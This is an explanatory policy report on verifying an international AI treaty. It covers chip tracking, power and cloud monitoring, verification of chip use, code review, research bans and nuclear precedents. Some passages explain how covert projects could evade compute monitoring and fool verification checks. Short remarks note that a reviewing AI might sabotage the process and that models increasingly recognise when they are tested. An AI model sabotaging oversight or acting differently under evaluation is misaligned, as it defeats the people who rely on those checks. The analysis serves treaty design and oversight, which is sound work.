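The United States is close to requiring some form of tracking. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act 42–0, but accounts differ on what that version requires. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that it did not force companies to add location tracking or a remote off-switch. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* cites a release from another House committee that lists location verification among the bill's requirements.

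*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the Senate had put the act into its version of the annual defence bill by November. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final package, which Congress still had to pass. According to Eastland, the act would make the Commerce Department require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The word "or" may let companies rely on stock checks. A treaty cap would also need to cover chips that stay in the country where they are made.

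Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which it had originally offered as an option. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or exactly how audits will establish location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It also has not announced penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict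 guidelines attached*.

Fleet Intelligence consists of a program on the customer's servers and a cloud service that receives its reports. Nvidia says the program collects only data about the machines, such as their power use, temperature, workload and faults. It can also check cryptographically that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. These checks work on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, so they don't cover many of the chips in the smuggling cases.

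The tool was built for data-centre managers, and it is better suited to enforcing export controls than to finding new algorithms. It could show an auditor that a chip in Malaysia was busy all week, but not whether the chip was running a familiar training method or a new one. It also covers only chips whose owners agree to install the software.

### Power and heat

Large clusters are easy to find because they use so much power, but small ones are very hard to find. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reported that xAI's Colossus data centre had 200,000 AI chips and needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. The next table applies this figure to smaller clusters.

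| Number of chips | Example | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Small experiments with new algorithms | 12 kilowatts |
| 16 | The draft treaty's cluster limit | 24 kilowatts |
| 760 | The limit in the US rule on remote access | 1.1 megawatts |
| 5,800 | The H100s that the Gatekeeper money could buy | 8.7 megawatts |
| 200,000 | Colossus | 300 megawatts |

A site that needs 300 megawatts has to arrange its supply with a power company months or years ahead, and its cooling equipment gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect from a distance. By contrast, a 12-kilowatt load is only about what a fast home charger for an electric car uses.

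A power meter can show that a building uses a lot of electricity but not why. Ansari considers power monitoring usable now for coarse detection, but says it can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling. No published study gives a rate of false alarms. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Many factories and office buildings use more than that.

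Energy use is also a poor guide to what a project has achieved. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a training run at the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP takes roughly a million kilowatt-hours, whether it uses a thousand H100s for a month or eight for ten years. With a method ten times as efficient, the same model would need only 100,000 kilowatt-hours, and an authority monitoring electricity use might conclude that the project posed less risk.

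Scher calls a cluster of eight H100s "effectively undetectable". He says he knows of no mechanism that could reliably find every such cluster, though he leaves a full analysis to others. The claim is plausible because the hardware fits in a single server and uses an unremarkable amount of power. Suppose a country has a million buildings that use at least 12 kilowatts, and ten of them contain secret clusters. If a sensor wrongly flagged 1% of the other buildings, inspectors would have to visit about 10,000 buildings that have no cluster.

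The draft treaty makes the search even harder because it lets people own as many as sixteen H100s without declaring them. Inspectors who found eight would have no evidence of a violation until they knew what the chips had been used for.

Scher's claim is about finding all small clusters, and finding some of them is much easier. A seller may remember an unusual order, or someone in the project may talk. Occasional discoveries might be enough to deter a company whose staff could go to prison, but they would be less reassuring to a government that feared a single successful project. Spreading training over many sites could further weaken a limit on clusters, since several small clusters might together do the work of a large one.

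### Renting from a cloud provider

A researcher who rents chips leaves more traces than one who owns them. Cloud providers already record what type of hardware each customer uses, for how many hours, and how much data passes between the machines, because they need this information to send bills and detect fraud. Ansari considers it usable for regulation now, but each provider sees only its own customers, and privately owned chips generate no billing records.

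One proposal would have providers add up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at code or data, and issue a warning as the total approached a regulatory limit. This could work well for large training runs. But if the warning came at a tenth of the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3, a customer renting eight chips around the clock would take four years to trigger it. A customer could also avoid a warning by splitting the work among several providers, unless the providers shared their records.

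The US rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule requires exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether companies in restricted countries own or control them. The rule can also apply to chips already installed in a data centre if it later starts renting them to such companies. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

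These checks establish who the customer is, which matters most when the law restricts particular countries or companies. They help less against a researcher at a reputable university who has discovered a prohibited technique. Even enforcing the US rule requires some knowledge of what customers do, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. Someone has to check that a customer claiming the exemption is not training a language model instead.

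### Checking what known chips do

Chip-use verification could fill that gap. It means checking what known chips are doing without relying on the owner's word.

The simplest form of compute monitoring uses physical signs, such as power use and traffic between chips, to infer what kind of job is running. Software trained on records from an MIT computing centre identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, according to Ansari. The users in the test had no reason to hide anything, and nobody has systematically measured how well the method works against deliberate disguise. The method also doesn't distinguish new training methods from old ones.

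*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes more demanding verification methods for rival governments. It focuses on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Running 3,000 H100s for three months would perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the EU's threshold. Three of the paper's six layers of verification are technical, and the others depend on people, such as whistleblowers.

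Security features inside the chips could record traces of their activity, which inspectors would analyse without seeing the owner's secrets. Alternatively, devices attached to the network could copy data passing between chips and compare it with what the declared job should produce. Sensors could instead measure power consumption to estimate how much computing took place, and trusted machines would then check whether the jobs were declared accurately and added up to that total.

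An inspector can check a declared job by repeating part of it, an idea Scher and Thiergart credit partly to a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit. The owner provides the code, the data and saved copies of the model from different stages of training. The inspector picks a saved copy at random, runs the code from that point and checks that the result matches the next copy.

The inspector doesn't have to repeat everything. If a fraction f of the declared work is false, the chance that n random checks catch at least one false piece is

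1 − (1 − f)^n

In a data centre with 10,000 chips, a secret project using 100 of them accounts for 1% of the work. With 300 checks, the inspector has a 95% chance of catching it. If the project uses only eight chips, the chance falls to 21%, and the inspector would need about 3,700 checks to get back to 95%. These figures assume that every check gives a clear answer, but the same code can give slightly different results on different runs. Baker and colleagues also list how to detect code and data designed to fool these checks as an unsolved problem.

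Inspectors also have to make sure that the declared jobs account for all of the chips' time. An owner might show that too few unexplained hours remain for a large training run. But even one per cent of a year's work by 10,000 H100s is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the draft treaty allows in a single run. It is also enough for over a thousand experiments of 10^21 FLOP, a size researchers might use to test a new algorithm. Monitoring could therefore rule out large training runs fairly well and still leave enough compute for plenty of secret research.

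Most of this technology isn't ready. Repeating another country's training run requires a computing centre that both sides trust with their secrets, and no such centre exists. Baker and colleagues think determined governments could probably get around the technical layers until much more research is done on them.

Counting operations on the chip itself is also some way off. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they were designed to find faults, and the chip's owner can access them through its control software. One alternative would put up to 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each of which would disable the chip once it had used an authorised amount of computing. Together the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take eighteen months to four years to develop, and four more years to become widespread.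 Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about a separate secure processor that monitors the chip from outside. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing hardware.

Ansari argues that such devices don't have to be unbreakable, as long as tampering leaves evidence that an inspector can find. That is a reasonable standard for a declared data centre, where a broken seal would bring an immediate investigation, but it is less useful if nobody knows where the chip is.

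Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a very slow link to the outside. They could still answer users' questions, which involves sending small amounts of text, but they couldn't efficiently join other groups for a large training run. This limit requires no access to the owner's code, but it wouldn't prevent small experiments, since the earlier examples involved only eight chips.

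### Looking for the algorithm itself

Even a perfect count of operations would not reveal a secret method, so Scher proposes two ways to check for the method itself. In the first, anyone who wants to train on a monitored cluster has to submit the code. Reviewers, probably relying mostly on AI, check that every method in it was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. The reviewers could report only whether the code complied, without showing it to human inspectors.

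This check relies on the fact that using an algorithm to train a model can take far more compute than discovering it. Suppose a covert group with sixteen H100s finds a method 125 times as efficient as today's. The dangerous model in the earlier example would then need 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the draft treaty's cap. The group's own chips would take about four years to train it, while a thousand H100s in a commercial data centre could do it in about 23 days. To use the data centre, the group would have to show its method to the reviewers. The reviewers might refuse permission, and the authority would learn that its cap was too high.

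Reviewers can check only the code they receive, so inspectors also need proof that the chips run that code and nothing else. Getting that proof involves all the unsolved problems of chip-use verification. The reviewing AI must be good enough to recognise a new idea, and developers must not be able to trick it. Scher adds that the AI itself might try to sabotage the process.

Novelty is also hard to define. Engineers change training code constantly, and a strict reviewer could reject many harmless changes. Better training data may not appear in the code. If most measured efficiency gains come from data, as Epoch AI's essay suggests, a reviewer could approve every line of code and still miss the improvement. Scher proposes reviewing the data too, but methods to prove which data went into a model are not ready. Treaty drafters would also struggle to define which improvements are forbidden.

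The other check is to test finished models. If a treaty limits compute and bans research, models should stop getting much better. A model that performs far better than expected from its declared training needs an explanation.

Ho and colleagues' 2025 capability scale gives an idea of how large the difference might be. At their rate of 0.168 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, a method ten times as efficient should add

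0.168 × ln(10) ≈ 0.39 points

That is roughly two-thirds of the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and careful testers might well notice it. A method 1.2 times as efficient would add only 0.03 points, which would be easy to mistake for chance. Thirteen such improvements would together give a tenfold gain, but if they arrived over several years, testers might never see a sudden jump.

An unexplained gain could come from a secret algorithm, but also from distillation, undeclared training or preparation for the test. Scher notes that researchers still can't predict very well how training inputs affect a model's abilities, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. He therefore treats a surprising score as a reason to investigate, not as proof. Testers also have to be sure that they received the model the developer actually uses.

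Neither code review nor model tests can detect a project that trains its model on hidden chips and never shows it to anyone. If the group in the example had a thousand hidden H100s instead of sixteen, it could train the model in about 23 days without submitting any code. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres as a separate task from checking declared ones. The two checks could keep a secret method off the world's largest clusters, but the outcome would still depend on how much hardware remains undiscovered.

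### Hidden enrichment plants

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq declared under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had also been enriching uranium at sites it had not declared. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, it was installing calutrons, machines that separate types of uranium with large magnets. It planned to install ninety, and eight were running by the time of the war.

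Calutrons use a great deal of electricity. Buried cables reportedly supplied Tarmiya from a 150-megawatt substation several kilometres away, so the building's power supply didn't look unusual. A substation of that size could support 100,000 AI chips at 1.5 kilowatts each. American aircraft bombed the site during the war without knowing its purpose. The evidence of enrichment came from an Iraqi defector and from traces of enriched uranium on the clothes of hostages whom Iraq had held at its main nuclear centre. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the calutrons away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

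Enrichment has since become much easier to hide. Many early plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. One of these, the K-25 plant in Tennessee, covered 44 acres. Modern plants spin the gas in centrifuges instead, which takes about 50 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit (the unit engineers use to measure enrichment), compared with about 2,400 for diffusion.

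Enriching the 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a bomb takes roughly 5,000 separative work units. Over a year, this would draw an average of 1.4 megawatts with diffusion but only 29 kilowatts with centrifuges, about as much as nineteen AI chips. Older centrifuges use more power, and a plant also has other equipment to run, but a centrifuge plant's total consumption is far too small to stand out.

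| Hidden programme | Scale | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tarmiya, Iraq, 1991 | 90 calutrons planned | A defector, traces of uranium and photographs by inspectors |
| Natanz, Iran, 2002 | Underground halls for about 50,000 centrifuges | An exiled opposition group made it public |
| Libya, 2003 | Parts for thousands of centrifuges | Intelligence on the suppliers and the seizure of a shipment |
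| Fordow, Iran, 2009 | Room for about 3,000 centrifuges under a mountain | Western intelligence, after which Iran admitted it to the IAEA |
| Yongbyon, North Korea, 2010 | About 2,000 centrifuges, according to North Korea | North Korea showed it to visiting American scientists |

There is no public account of electricity use or heat revealing any of these programmes. Satellite images helped reveal Natanz and Fordow, where Iran had to dig large underground halls, but a cluster of eight chips needs no construction. The Libyan case supports Scher and Thiergart's advice to follow the supply chain, since investigators found the parts before Libya had a working plant.

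AI experiments leave less lasting evidence than work with uranium, which leaves physical traces that are hard to clean up. In 2003, inspectors found particles of enriched uranium at an Iranian workshop even though Iran had renovated the building. An AI experiment leaves files, which their owner can delete, and used chips look the same whatever they have computed.

Physics also fixes how much enrichment a bomb needs. Centrifuges reduced the energy per unit of enrichment, but a bomb still took about 5,000 units, so the IAEA could keep using the same quantities to judge how close a country was to a weapon. A better training algorithm, however, reduces the computing a dangerous model needs. If a secret algorithm cut that requirement to a tenth, regulators would still be using the old figure.

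Large numbers of centrifuges have few innocent uses outside the nuclear industry, so finding them in an unexpected place is strong evidence. But AI chips are ordinary business equipment, so an inspector who finds some still has to work out what they were used for.

AI chips are easier to monitor than centrifuges in one respect, because only a handful of companies can make advanced chips, whereas Iran, Pakistan and North Korea learned to build their own centrifuges. A covert project can't make its own H100s, so governments that controlled the factories could keep track of nearly every new chip. They would have much less control over the millions of chips already sold.

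## Restricting the research and redesigning the limits

Hardware monitoring can't reliably find a few people using a few chips to look for a better algorithm. Some researchers therefore want governments to restrict this research. Others would keep it legal and design limits that lose their effect more slowly. Either approach could make a secret breakthrough less rewarding, easier to detect, or less harmful.

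### What the draft treaty would forbid

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they don't think compute limits would hold without it. They worry about better algorithms for today's kind of AI, and also about approaches outside deep learning, which might need so little hardware that no chip limit would affect them. They point out that people learn from far less data than today's models do, which suggests that much better algorithms are possible.

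The draft would restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or greatly reduce the compute it needs
- methods for training a model across scattered sites or for evading the compute thresholds
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would classify this research as "controlled" or "prohibited" and could revise the boundary between the two as the field changed. Countries could allow controlled research under monitoring, but they would have to prevent prohibited research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. These rules would apply even when a company in one country employs a researcher in a second to run chips in a third. Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal.

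Each country would also set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries, so that a researcher who stumbled on a much better algorithm could warn the authority without telling everyone else. This would work best if people who reported promptly were safe from punishment.

### How much a ban might slow progress

Most researchers would probably stop if their work became a crime. *Why a research ban that seems extreme*, from If Anyone Builds It, guesses that a ban on publishing new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies. Scher speculates that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, depending on how credible enforcement is. Both guesses could be right, because the few people who continued might have government funding.

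To turn Scher's range into years, we need an assumption about how progress depends on effort. The simplest is that the logarithm of efficiency grows at a rate proportional to effort. Cutting effort to a tenth then makes a cap last ten times as long. But researchers often duplicate one another's work, so losing nine-tenths of them might slow progress by less than nine-tenths. If the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of effort, cutting effort to a tenth reduces that rate to about a third.

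The table applies both assumptions to the earlier example, in which a dangerous model takes 100 times as much compute as the cap allows. It gives the number of years until the model fits under the cap.

| Remaining research effort | 3× a year before the ban, proportional | 3× a year before the ban, square root | 10× a year before the ban, proportional | 10× a year before the ban, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
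| 100% | 4.2 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 42 | 13 | 20 | 6.3 |
| 1% | 419 | 42 | 200 | 20 |

Nobody can predict the field centuries ahead, so the longest figures are not forecasts. The published rates also come from years when research effort was growing quickly. If the number of researchers stayed constant, progress might slow further as good ideas became harder to find. Still, under every assumption in the table, a ban that cut research effort to a tenth would at least triple how long the cap lasts.

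Whether effort falls that far depends mostly on governments. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. The DeepSeek-V3 report lists 199 authors, about 4% of that number. One covert programme of that size could therefore keep effort at about 4% of its old level even if everyone else stopped.

A ban would also make sudden breakthroughs rarer. Suppose that at present levels of research effort, a breakthrough as large as the transformer arrives at random about once a decade. The chance of at least one such breakthrough within ten years is then 63%. If a ban cut effort to a tenth and the rate fell in proportion, the chance would drop to about 10%. But anyone who made such a discovery under a ban would have a strong reason to hide it, so the authority would need a way to find out about it.

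### Checking people and organisations

Capable researchers are easier to watch than chips because there are few of them. According to Scher and colleagues, David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research laboratory, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with an enormous compute budget to build a frontier model. Interviewing all 5,000 technical staff at leading companies once a year would take about 20 interviews per working day. Interviewing the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences would take about 280.

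Scher's catalogue contains 28 mechanisms. Eight are aimed at covert projects and twelve at organisations that have declared themselves to the authorities. The other eight concern the use of known chips and the spread of dangerous models and methods. The table shows some of the mechanisms that rely on people.

| Mechanism | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for whistleblowers | The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 | Somebody inside has to be willing to talk |
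| Interviews with researchers and officials | Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can interview staff | People can lie, and lie detectors are unreliable |
| Searches and short-notice inspections | The same convention allows them at any site, but no country has yet requested one | Inspectors need to know where to look |
| Resident auditors | US nuclear power plants have had them since 1978 | They can watch only known organisations |
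| Signed statements from several employees | Executives of US companies must certify their accounts | A competent violator can arrange false statements |
| Review of research plans in advance | Ethics boards review research on human subjects | It mostly prevents accidental violations |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective ways to find covert projects. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines it collects, but a secret state programme would probably pay no fine, so governments would have to fund the rewards themselves. The draft treaty would also cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped someone from reporting a violation, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

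Rewards would raise the chance of a leak most in larger teams. In the earlier illustration, each member of a project had a 1% chance of leaking the secret in a given year. If rewards and protection doubled that to 2%, the yearly chance of a leak would rise from 18% to 33% for a team of 20, but only from 3% to 6% for a team of three. A very small team could stay hidden for years, though it would have fewer people to do the research.

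Inspections could then confirm a tip. Research usually leaves notes, code and records of experiments, which a search might find. Under the draft treaty, a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and other countries could check people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each country would face at most twenty inspections a year. That might be enough to follow up good intelligence, but not to search at random, since visiting the 10,000 wrongly flagged buildings in the earlier example would take 500 years.

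A larger weakness of the draft is that an inspection needs the agreement of every member of the treaty's Executive Council. The first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse one. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries' intelligence services would keep working on the problem, but inspectors would still be unable to enter the site.

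Auditors and monitoring software would work better at established laboratories, which have known offices and staff. Scher also suggests that researchers at high-risk organisations could work in secure rooms without personal devices. These measures would make secret research at a company such as OpenAI much harder, but they would not affect researchers who had moved to a country that refused to cooperate, which Barnett raises as a possibility.

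Governments could give those researchers a reason to stay. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 after the Soviet Union collapsed, kept former weapons scientists in peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, twice the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. Well-paid legal work makes secret work less attractive, although it may not sway someone with an ideological motive.

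### Free speech and nuclear secrets

Scientists have kept dangerous research secret before. In 1940, physicists in the United States voluntarily withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites this case in examining how American law might treat restrictions on AI research.

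The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made such secrecy compulsory. Under its "born secret" rule, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing nuclear material is secret from the moment anyone creates it, unless the government releases it. The rule covers private companies and universities as well as government laboratories.

The Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rule for nuclear weapons information has survived for eighty years, but the courts have hardly tested it. In 1979, a federal district court blocked a magazine called *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter on the subject, so the Supreme Court never ruled. Prosecutions for leaking nuclear secrets are also rare, partly because a trial could reveal more of them.

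It is also hard to know how much the rule slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Nine countries now have them, and no other group is publicly known to have any. Mark and Scher suggest that secrecy may have helped only indirectly. Anyone who learned how to build a bomb would still need uranium or plutonium, but someone who learned of a better training algorithm might need only chips that are already on sale.

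An American law against publishing AI research would probably face a harder test in court. Because the First Amendment protects free speech, judges presume that a ban on publication is unconstitutional. To defend one on national security grounds, the government has to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The government had clear evidence of what nuclear weapons could do, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated comparable destruction.

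Code may also count as speech. In the 1990s, the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a PhD student, that he needed an export licence to publish his encryption program. He sued and won. *Restricting dangerous research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says the ruling left the government unable to enforce its export controls on encryption code. Mark and Scher are more cautious, because the case never reached the Supreme Court and does not bind other courts. They expect judges to protect training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not model weights, which only machines can use.

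Governments have legally safer options. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept a licensing system for powerful models if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and a right of appeal. They also argue that the First Amendment doesn't cover hardware, although Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* treats whether limits on computing are constitutional as an open question. American law therefore seems more likely to allow limits on chips and finished models than limits on ideas. This poses a difficulty for the treaty, because small-scale research on ideas is what its other limits are most likely to miss.

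*Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, makes a broader objection. It argues that a ban would rest on speculation, halt scientific progress and break with the American tradition of free thought. ITIF prefers incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems. It also warns that countries which restrict inquiry fall behind, but rivals would face the same restrictions under a treaty that everyone obeyed. Monitoring incidents makes sense if society can recover from the first serious accident, and supporters of a ban fear that it might not.

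### Repression, definitions and hidden programmes

A system for tracking researchers could outlast the danger that justified it. Scher warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people enormous power. This argument will not persuade anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off, since a government could abuse a register of researchers immediately.

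Safeguards can conflict with verification. To prevent misconduct, the draft would let a researcher's government sit in when foreign inspectors interview the researcher. But a researcher who knew about a secret government programme would be unlikely to mention it with an official in the room. Anonymous reporting channels would avoid that problem and are among the least intrusive measures in Scher's catalogue.

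Dangerous research is hard to define precisely. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information on particular subjects, whereas the draft treaty restricts research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence. Researchers may not know whether an idea will do that until they have tested it. A cheaper way to train a medical model might work equally well for a general-purpose one. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledges that telling benign AI from dangerous AI is a challenge for verification. An official body could answer questions about borderline projects, but a broad definition would still stop useful work and a narrow one would still allow some dangerous research.

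Governments could use national security as a reason to hide their own projects. The draft treaty gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, partly because armies and intelligence agencies would not accept it otherwise. Scher suggests that leaders could publicly declare secret AI research a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. In 1973, the director of the CIA ordered his staff to report any activities outside the agency's legal role. A similar order would give potential whistleblowers some protection, though a leader who had approved a secret programme could issue one dishonestly.

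All the methods that track people become less useful if AI systems do the research. The 1% to 10% range would also lose much of its meaning, because a few people could direct thousands of AI systems doing research.

Scher suggests restricting the AI systems in response. Known chips could be limited to running approved models, or software could check users' requests and the models' answers for forbidden research. A treaty might also limit computer code to 5% of a new model's training data, to keep the model from becoming good at AI research. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people. But these measures depend on finding almost every relevant chip, because running a model takes so little hardware, so the research ban would be much easier to enforce if it began before models good at AI research existed.

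### Limits that fail more slowly

Regular revision can keep a compute threshold in step with published progress. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals whose suggested schedules vary widely. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments meet in Geneva at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler suggest revisions as often as every couple of months.

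US regulators following ordinary procedure would struggle to keep up. Mark and Scher write that a major rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 60 days open to public comment and another 90 days in final review. That adds up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. Collecting new information from companies can require a separate approval that takes more than 200 days. The table shows how much a cap's safety margin shrinks while regulators wait.

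| Time between revisions | Efficiency grows 3× a year | Efficiency grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 240 days | 2.1-fold | 4.5-fold |
| One year | 3-fold | 10-fold |

Congress could exempt an AI agency from most of these steps. Agencies can also skip public comment when they have "good cause", and a 2012 government survey found that they issued about a third of federal rules without advance notice. A treaty body could act even faster if its members had agreed beforehand to let it.

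Revision cannot correct for progress that nobody has published, so the cap also needs a margin. Suppose regulators revise it every year, public methods improve threefold in that time, and someone might be hiding a tenfold breakthrough. Suppose too that the estimate of what a dangerous model needs could be ten times too high. The margin then has to be

3 × 10 × 10 = 300

If the best estimate for the dangerous model is 10^26 FLOP, the cap should be about 3 × 10^23. Revising the cap every two months would reduce the required margin to a factor of 120 and allow a cap of about 8 × 10^23. Both are below the draft treaty's cap of 10^24. Frequent revision helps, but most of the margin covers things regulators don't know.

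The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start regulating models at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. By the erosion formula, algorithmic progress would offset that ten-thousandfold difference in about eight years at 3× a year, or four years at 10×. But a threshold of 10^21 FLOP would cover many ordinary experiments.

Regulators could instead act on what a model can do. This would catch a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to fall below the compute threshold, provided that regulators got to test it. The tests are still unreliable, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that testing cannot certify a model as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite Righetti's argument that a model that cannot answer difficult biology questions is unlikely to help someone make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous.

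Miotti and Wasil would require developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe, so an unclear test result would count against release. That might limit the damage from a company with a secret method, because the company would have to explain an unexpectedly capable model. A group that never submits its model would be unaffected. Capability tests also can't happen until the model exists, and by then its owner may have made copies.

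A rule based on a developer's size keeps covering a large company however efficient its methods become, but it misses a small group with an exceptional algorithm. A rule that combined size, compute and capability would leave fewer gaps among known developers.

The EU and Californian laws described earlier already do this in part, since the European Commission can revise its threshold or act on a model's capabilities, and California places extra duties on the largest companies. Two earlier American measures, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and California's SB 1047, would also have let officials revise their thresholds, but the government later rescinded the order and the governor vetoed the bill. None of these measures bans research into better algorithms, and when Mark and Scher wrote, no US agency had the authority to classify AI research.

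Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty stricter than these laws but short of a full ban. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Better security would make it harder for a covert group to steal an efficient algorithm, but it would also keep the algorithm out of public view, so the authority would have to learn of it from the auditors.

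A limit that lasts a few years can still be useful if governments spend the time on defences. The draft treaty would let people keep running existing models, which could help with this work. Scher and colleagues doubt that the work would be enough, partly because attackers might gain new abilities before defenders had finished. Unlike most of the other remedies, though, defences can reduce the harm from a secret project that nobody detects.

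### Reducing the motive

Governments would have less reason to cheat if they could get much of what they wanted legally. Under the draft treaty, members could buy AI chips and keep using their data centres under supervision. Non-members could not normally buy chips, and members could also stop them from renting computing time or using AI models. Membership would therefore be valuable even to a government that doubted the danger.

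Some of the proposals go further and would create a shared international laboratory. In Bilge's version, the laboratory would build all models above 10^23 FLOP, and models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP would be prohibited. If every member could use the results, a secret national project would offer a smaller advantage. But the laboratory would keep discovering better methods, and people who learned them there could take them home, where they would make an effective secret project easier to build.

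The earlier deterrence formula shows how sharing benefits could deter cheating. With a gain of 10 from successful cheating and a loss of 30 if caught, cheating is worthwhile when the chance of detection is below 25%. If shared benefits reduced the gain to 5, this threshold would fall to 14%. If a violator who was caught also lost shared benefits worth 5, it would fall to about 13%. Most of the improvement comes from the smaller gain from cheating.

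Sharing the benefits would not remove a separate motive, the fear of a rival. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the rules elsewhere, another country might catch up within a couple of years. Each government would therefore want proof that the others had stopped, and getting it would involve the same difficulties of inspecting secret sites.

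Scher and colleagues see no political will for a halt yet, so they suggest starting with measures that build confidence and make AI development more transparent, and adding stricter limits later. This would let each side test the other's honesty while the stakes are lower. It would also give chips and efficient algorithms more time to spread before the strict limits began.

Slowing research might be easier to agree on than halting it. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed slowing AI research to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Suppose a compute cap with a hundredfold margin had begun that month. For the margin to last until the start of 2040, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow by no more than about 1.4× a year.

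If efficiency would otherwise grow 3× a year, research effort would have to fall to about 31% of its present level when progress is proportional to effort, or 10% when progress is proportional to the square root of effort. At 10× a year, the figures are 15% and 2%. In the 2% case, one covert programme the size of DeepSeek's would be enough to break the cap before 2040.
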